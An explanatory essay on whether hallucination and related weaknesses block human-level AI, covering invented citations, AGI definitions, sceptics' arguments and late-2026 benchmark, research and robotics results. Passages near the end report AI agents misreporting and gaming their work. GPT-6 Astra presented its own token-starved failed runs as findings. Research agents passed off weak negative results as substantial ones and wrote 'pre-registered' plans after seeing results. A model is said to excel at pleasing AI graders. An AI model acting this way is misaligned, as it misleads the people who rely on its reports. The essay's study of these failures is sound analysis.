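The cause of the invented references in papers is clearer, though still not certain. The rate of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose. Zhao and colleagues also estimated authors' use of language models from the wording of their abstracts. Invented references were more common in papers with stronger signs of AI writing and in fields with more of such writing. The correlation across fields was 0.44, so estimated AI use accounts for about a fifth of the variation between them.

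Other changes could contribute to that correlation. Researchers whose papers contained invented references had usually published less before 2023, and newcomers may make more mistakes with or without AI. Topaz and colleagues also list deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) as possible sources. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) notes that the overall trend does not establish who or what produced any individual citation.

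Even if language models produced nearly all of the invented references, the rise would not show that the models were getting worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the steep increase from mid-2024 may reflect new search and research assistants, which made it easier to produce references in bulk. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), ten models produced no formal citations in 3,030 responses when nobody asked for any. The researchers conclude that the request induces fabrication, which is not intrinsic to the models. That conclusion goes too far, because a response without citations cannot contain a false one. But the result shows why a change in what people ask for can raise the number of invented references even if the models stay the same.

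## Whether these failures stand in the way of human-level intelligence

Whether falling error rates show that models are approaching human-level intelligence depends on what "human-level" means. Hallucination matters much more in some published definitions than in others.

### Three definitions

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, including Gary Marcus, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It tests ten abilities, including reasoning, mathematics, vision and memory, and each counts for up to 10 points out of 100. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistics on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57.

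Avoiding hallucination is worth four of the 100 points. It falls under memory retrieval, along with fluency in producing ideas and words. One sample question is about Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, and the correct answer is that he never fought there. Both models scored zero on avoiding hallucination, so full marks would have raised GPT-5 from 57 to 61. Both also scored zero on the ten points for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience.

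The equal weights are open to challenge. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system could earn nine points for speed while retaining nothing from one session to the next, and asks whether anyone should call it generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a high total can hide a crippling weakness, and recommend publishing all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) changes the way of averaging instead. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores as fractions, the total is

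AGI_p = [(s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. A lower p makes weak abilities count for more, and as p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. The table shows the results for GPT-5's published scores.

| Way of averaging | GPT-5 as tested | If it never hallucinated | If it had full memory storage |
|---|---|---|---|
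| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 57% | 61% | 67% |
| p = 0.5 | 49% | 53% | 64% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 0% | 61% |

Memory storage matters more than hallucination in every row. The geometric mean is too sensitive to be a good measure on its own, since raising the memory storage score from zero to 10% of the maximum would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 0% to 49%.

In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026), Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, uses a definition based on results, asking whether an AI equals most human experts at most of the intellectual work people can do with a computer. This standard requires more skill than an educated adult has, but leaves out physical work and dealing with other people. Under this definition, a hallucination counts only if it spoils the result. Mollick judges that Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" meets the standard and writes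 that its unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations".

A third definition comes from François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning tests. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. A model that had memorised the answer to every exam question would know a great deal but might still score badly on this measure. The definition does not directly include hallucination.

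### People's own false memories

None of these definitions requires freedom from error, a standard that people could not meet. In 1995, the psychologists Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott gave people lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", that left out an obvious related word, in this case "sleep". In one experiment, people falsely recalled the missing word for about 40% of the lists. Some patients with brain damage confabulate, or give detailed false accounts of their past without intending to deceive.

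The word-list errors resemble the ones that Cheang and colleagues found hardest to detect in Llama 3. In those, a strong association, such as that between Barack Obama and Chicago, led the model to give a wrong birthplace. People and chatbots are less alike when it comes to arbitrary facts. Someone who has never heard of Adam Kalai will normally say so when asked for his birthday, whereas a chatbot may give a date.

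Judging models by a human standard would therefore depend more on when they abstain than on whether they ever err. By that standard, the best models have improved a lot. Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to only 4% of the AA-Omniscience questions it failed to answer correctly. But the test invites models to abstain. A proper comparison would give the same questions and instructions to carefully chosen people, because a lawyer rarely has to answer questions about chemistry, while a chatbot often does.

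A model also doesn't have to stop guessing to become more capable. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 led Artificial Analysis's index of general ability in July 2026 with a score of 61, while its hallucination rate rose to 50% in the same release.

### What the sceptics would build instead

Most sceptics now focus on abilities they think language models lack, rather than on hallucination. LeCun's proposed system would try out sequences of actions inside its world model and carry out the one with the best predicted result. Asked about the car wash, it would predict that a person who walked there would arrive without the car.

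Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, wants agents that learn from experience by acting, observing the consequences and adjusting for as long as they run. He objects that language models learn what people would say but get no feedback from the world on whether it was right. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* is nonetheless popular with supporters of scaling. It argues that general methods able to use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In 2025, Sutton said he doubted that language models were an example of this, because they depend so heavily on text that people wrote.

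Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, a system should be able to work out an unfamiliar task from a few examples or a little exploration, so his tests use puzzles that nobody could have studied for. The most recent version, ARC-AGI-3, puts the player in unfamiliar environments and counts how many actions the player takes to solve them.

Marcus wants to combine neural networks, which are good at recognising patterns, with symbolic systems, which store facts explicitly and apply rules to them. A rule such as "a person has one birthplace" would then hold every time, not just usually. In February 2025, he wrote that reasoning models would improve in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate huge amounts of verified data, but that the method was unlikely to work well in the open-ended real world. That prediction has proved more useful than his claim that pure scaling had failed.

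These proposals are compatible with each other. Peiyang Song, the survey author who told Live Science that scaling alone was unlikely to be enough, put world models, structured reasoning and interaction with the physical world on the same list.

### The case for continued scaling

Supporters of scaling argue mainly from its past results. According to Marcus, Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote in May 2022 that "The Game is Over!" and that the remaining work was to make models bigger, safer and more efficient. Amodei makes a more careful argument, which relies on broad training carrying over to new tasks.

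The argument gets stronger each time a model gains an ability that critics said would require a new design. Robotics is the latest case. Alex Albert of Anthropic wrote in November 2026 that it "will fall to the bitter lesson too", according to thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further when the company released GPT-6 Astra. He said that artificial general intelligence had arrived, Latent Space reports.

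AI systems' long record of success on tests is good evidence that they will eventually pass the next one too. It is weaker evidence about abilities that nobody has designed a test for, and most of the record consists of tasks that a computer can score.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, and published the results in March 2025. About 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. They answered before almost all of the results described below. The question also did not make clear whether "current approaches" included reinforcement learning on reasoning, which had then been in commercial use for a few months.

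### What models could do by late 2026

In mathematics and theoretical computer science, AI has helped produce results that almost no person could. Claude and Levent Alpöge produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. About a month earlier, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for a basic logic problem called 3-SAT needs exponential time. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that this result also came with a machine-checked proof. Neither result was in any training text, so they rule out the strong claim that next-token predictors can only recombine what people have written, though LeCun had already granted that such models do well in mathematics and programming.

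Chollet's test, ARC-AGI-3, measures a different ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9%. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said that Astra solved 96% of the levels in fewer actions than the foundation's human baseline. Learning an unfamiliar environment in fewer actions than people is close to what Chollet meant by intelligence.

According to MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, Astra took the test with software that preserved its reasoning between steps, while the older models in OpenAI's comparison ran under less favourable conditions. The size of Astra's lead is therefore uncertain. The ARC Prize team also cautioned that a near-perfect score does not prove general intelligence. Even if it does not, sceptics now need to point to a test that Astra fails.

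The robotics results bear on LeCun's claim about the physical world. In RoboDojo, a model controls a simulated two-armed robot using camera images. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Fable 5.2 also beat most systems built specifically to control robots, and Anthropic says its skills extended to tasks it was never trained on. A model without any understanding of physical cause and effect should not be able to do this. But the tasks were simulated and would mostly be easy for a person, and the model still missed over a third of the available score.

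### Research with and without a score

Research is a useful place to compare the two sides, because some of it has a clear measure of success and some doesn't.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models choose good experiments. It used eight tasks in AI research, such as selecting data for pretraining or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, wrote the code, ran it on a single GPU and reported the results. The model kept choosing new experiments until it had used 40 hours of GPU time. Twenty-four experts did the same tasks with the same coding agent, but without AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt was the baseline.

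They compared how much processor time models and experts needed to reach a given score, so a model that needed 20 hours when the expert needed 40 was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, at about a thirtieth of their cost. With only eight tasks, that figure for efficiency is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

The best models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Over nine months, those rates would multiply efficiency by eight and final scores by about one and a half. Models are getting faster at matching the experts' result more quickly than they are improving on it.

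Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an AI agent on research tasks that had no score. The tasks were the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had to write a paper on each question good enough for a top conference. It had six days, $3,000 of computing credit for the model, further credit for experiments, and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results.

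| | *TasteVal* | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent had to decide | Which experiments to run and what they showed | Also what evidence would answer the question, and when the work was good enough |
| Who judged the result | A scoring program | The authors of the original paper |
| Model | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Outcome | 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts | Both papers rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 |

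The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed hypotheses much like the original authors'. But they dismissed those hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts dozens of times, never received an acceptance, and responded mostly by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of the model credit unspent.

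Two papers are a very small sample, and reviewers who know that an AI wrote a paper may judge it harshly or prefer their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model and software does not explain them.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. There is good evidence of a gap but weaker evidence that it is growing, because Kirgis and colleagues, a group that includes all three, tested only one generation of models. Progress on open-ended tasks could also be fast but have started from a lower level.

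### Ordinary work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested AI models on its own work. The first round used six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. The models did better on coding and data analysis than on work that called for judgment.

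In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. When Epoch graded the work by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

The headline is a little harsher than the facts justify. Before publishing the October results, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt, and staff had begun to automate it. If each task is removed once a model can do it, models will always fail the tasks that remain. Epoch's employees are also specialists, and most well-educated adults would fail these tasks too. The results count against human-level AI on Mollick's definition but are weak evidence about whether AI meets the definition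 by Hendrycks and colleagues.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports even lower scores. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 19.3% on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, finance and law. The designers wanted tasks that would stay hard for future models, and safety filters blocked some attempts in biology and cybersecurity. No one person could do well in all eleven fields, so the scores show how far models have to go in expert work rather than how far they are from a typical human.

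One of Epoch's failures shows how hallucination can persist in a less obvious form. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, which is a plausible false statement presented as fact. A search engine could not have corrected it, because the error was in what Astra concluded from its own data. The Opus 4.8 agents similarly presented weak results as findings. This habit of claiming more than the evidence supports still holds the best models back, though Mollick may be right that simple hallucinations no longer do.

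Mollick's own trials with Fable 5.2 support this. The model chose a question about company registration fees, found the data and wrote a paper that he thought was better than most second-year doctoral students could write. But the paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. He had also asked it to register its methods in advance, but it kept the plans inside the project and wrote some after seeing earlier results, according to One Useful Thing.

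### Learning after deployment

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once the developer releases it. If a user corrects a mistake on Monday, the same model can make it again on Tuesday unless the software around it has saved the correction. Hendrycks and colleagues call the lack of lasting memory "perhaps the most significant bottleneck". They test whether a model can, for example, recall an address from earlier in the day or summarise the ending of a draft novel it read yesterday.

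Developers have two main substitutes, which are putting past material back into the prompt and storing it for the model to search. Hendrycks and colleagues regard both as workarounds that hide the weakness. Prompts also have a length limit. An agent that reads and writes 100,000 tokens in a working day would fill a one-million-token prompt in ten days, and a year of 250 working days would need 25 million tokens. Standard attention compares every token with every earlier one, so a prompt 25 times as long needs about 625 times as many comparisons.

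Stored notes avoid that problem but work only if the agent records the right things and finds them again. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. The agent needed one manual intervention, which the researchers considered avoidable, and it once lost track of where it had stored some credentials. A new employee might also do this once but would probably remember the location afterwards.

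The direct solution is to keep training the model on its experiences. But in fine-tuning experiments by Gekhman and colleagues and by Kaplan and colleagues, training on new facts made models forget others they had reliably recalled, although self-distillation prevented most of the loss. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding a small set of parameters that changes with experience while the main network stays fixed. Continued training also carries risks besides forgetting, since a model that learns from its users can learn their mistakes, and safety tests done before release would no longer describe the model in use.

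The workarounds have nevertheless gone further than Hendrycks and colleagues expected in 2025, when they wrote that long prompts would fail on tasks needing days or weeks of accumulated context. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 had directed more than 1,000 other agents for eight days and, starting from an empty folder, produced an operating system that starts up on a laptop. Software suits this approach because the code records what the agents have done, and tests show the next agent what still fails. Agents working on an open research question have no such record. Those that Kirgis and colleagues ran for six days drifted from explicit instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be.

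Lasting memory would not fix every failure at work. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic, but the result was cluttered. The model had the examples in its prompt and still failed to pick up what they had in common. That is closer to the weakness Chollet describes than to a memory problem, despite the near-perfect scores on his test.

### What produced the gains

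Developers publish too little about their models to divide the credit precisely, but some of the evidence isolates one cause.

Longer reasoning helps up to a point. The testing company Vals.ai ran Opus 5 on a programming test at five levels of reasoning effort. The Decoder reports that the model scored 76.7% at the lowest level, 82% at the second and 89.8% at the third, then about 88% at the two highest, where it tended to write more complicated programs with more errors. The model's parameters were the same at every level, so the gain of about 13 points came from reasoning alone.

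Jaffe and Sherburn gave every model the same coding agent, so the rise in *TasteVal* came from the models getting better at choosing experiments, not from better tools.

Pretraining has also continued to matter. OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 had a new base model, according to thezvi, and the company credits GPT-6 Astra to heavy investment in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. The architecture may have changed too. Latent Space calls Astra "lightly looped". A looped transformer runs the text through some of its layers more than once before producing each token, which adds computation without adding parameters. That would ease the limit on what a transformer can work out before it answers, while keeping attention and token-by-token generation.

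Reinforcement learning probably explains much of the difference in how well models do on verifiable and open-ended tasks, because it needs something to score. Kan and colleagues think OpenAI's newest models are unpleasant to work with because they combine very heavy reinforcement learning with poor fine-tuning data. They are guessing at OpenAI's methods from outside the company, but users report a pattern that fits. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems, often misjudges what the user wanted, and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly.

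Whether all this vindicates scaling depends on what scaling means. If it means training a larger network to predict more text, Marcus was right that it would not be enough, and the laboratories conceded this when they moved to reasoning models. The record strongly supports scaling in the broader sense of putting more computation into general methods. Amodei's list of seven factors already included a training objective that can keep growing, and reinforcement learning provides one.

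The sceptics can each claim part of the credit. Models now learn from the consequences of their actions, as Sutton wanted, but only before release and on tasks that developers design. Lean and other checking programs are symbolic systems of the kind Marcus favours, but they are separate from the network, which writes the proofs. LeCun has the weakest claim so far, because the advances in mathematics, unfamiliar games and robot control all came from language models and didn't require the separate world model he proposes, though the networks may have learned something like one internally.

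Experts still disagree about whether the same methods will work where nobody can write a scoring program. Marcus doubted it in 2025, and Amodei's one reservation about the method itself also concerned tasks that are hard to verify. Developers can try training on expert or AI judgments instead, but this may reward whatever impresses the judge. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. If papers from those models still fail in the same ways after another year of progress in mathematics, the sceptics will have a much stronger case than they can make from hallucination.
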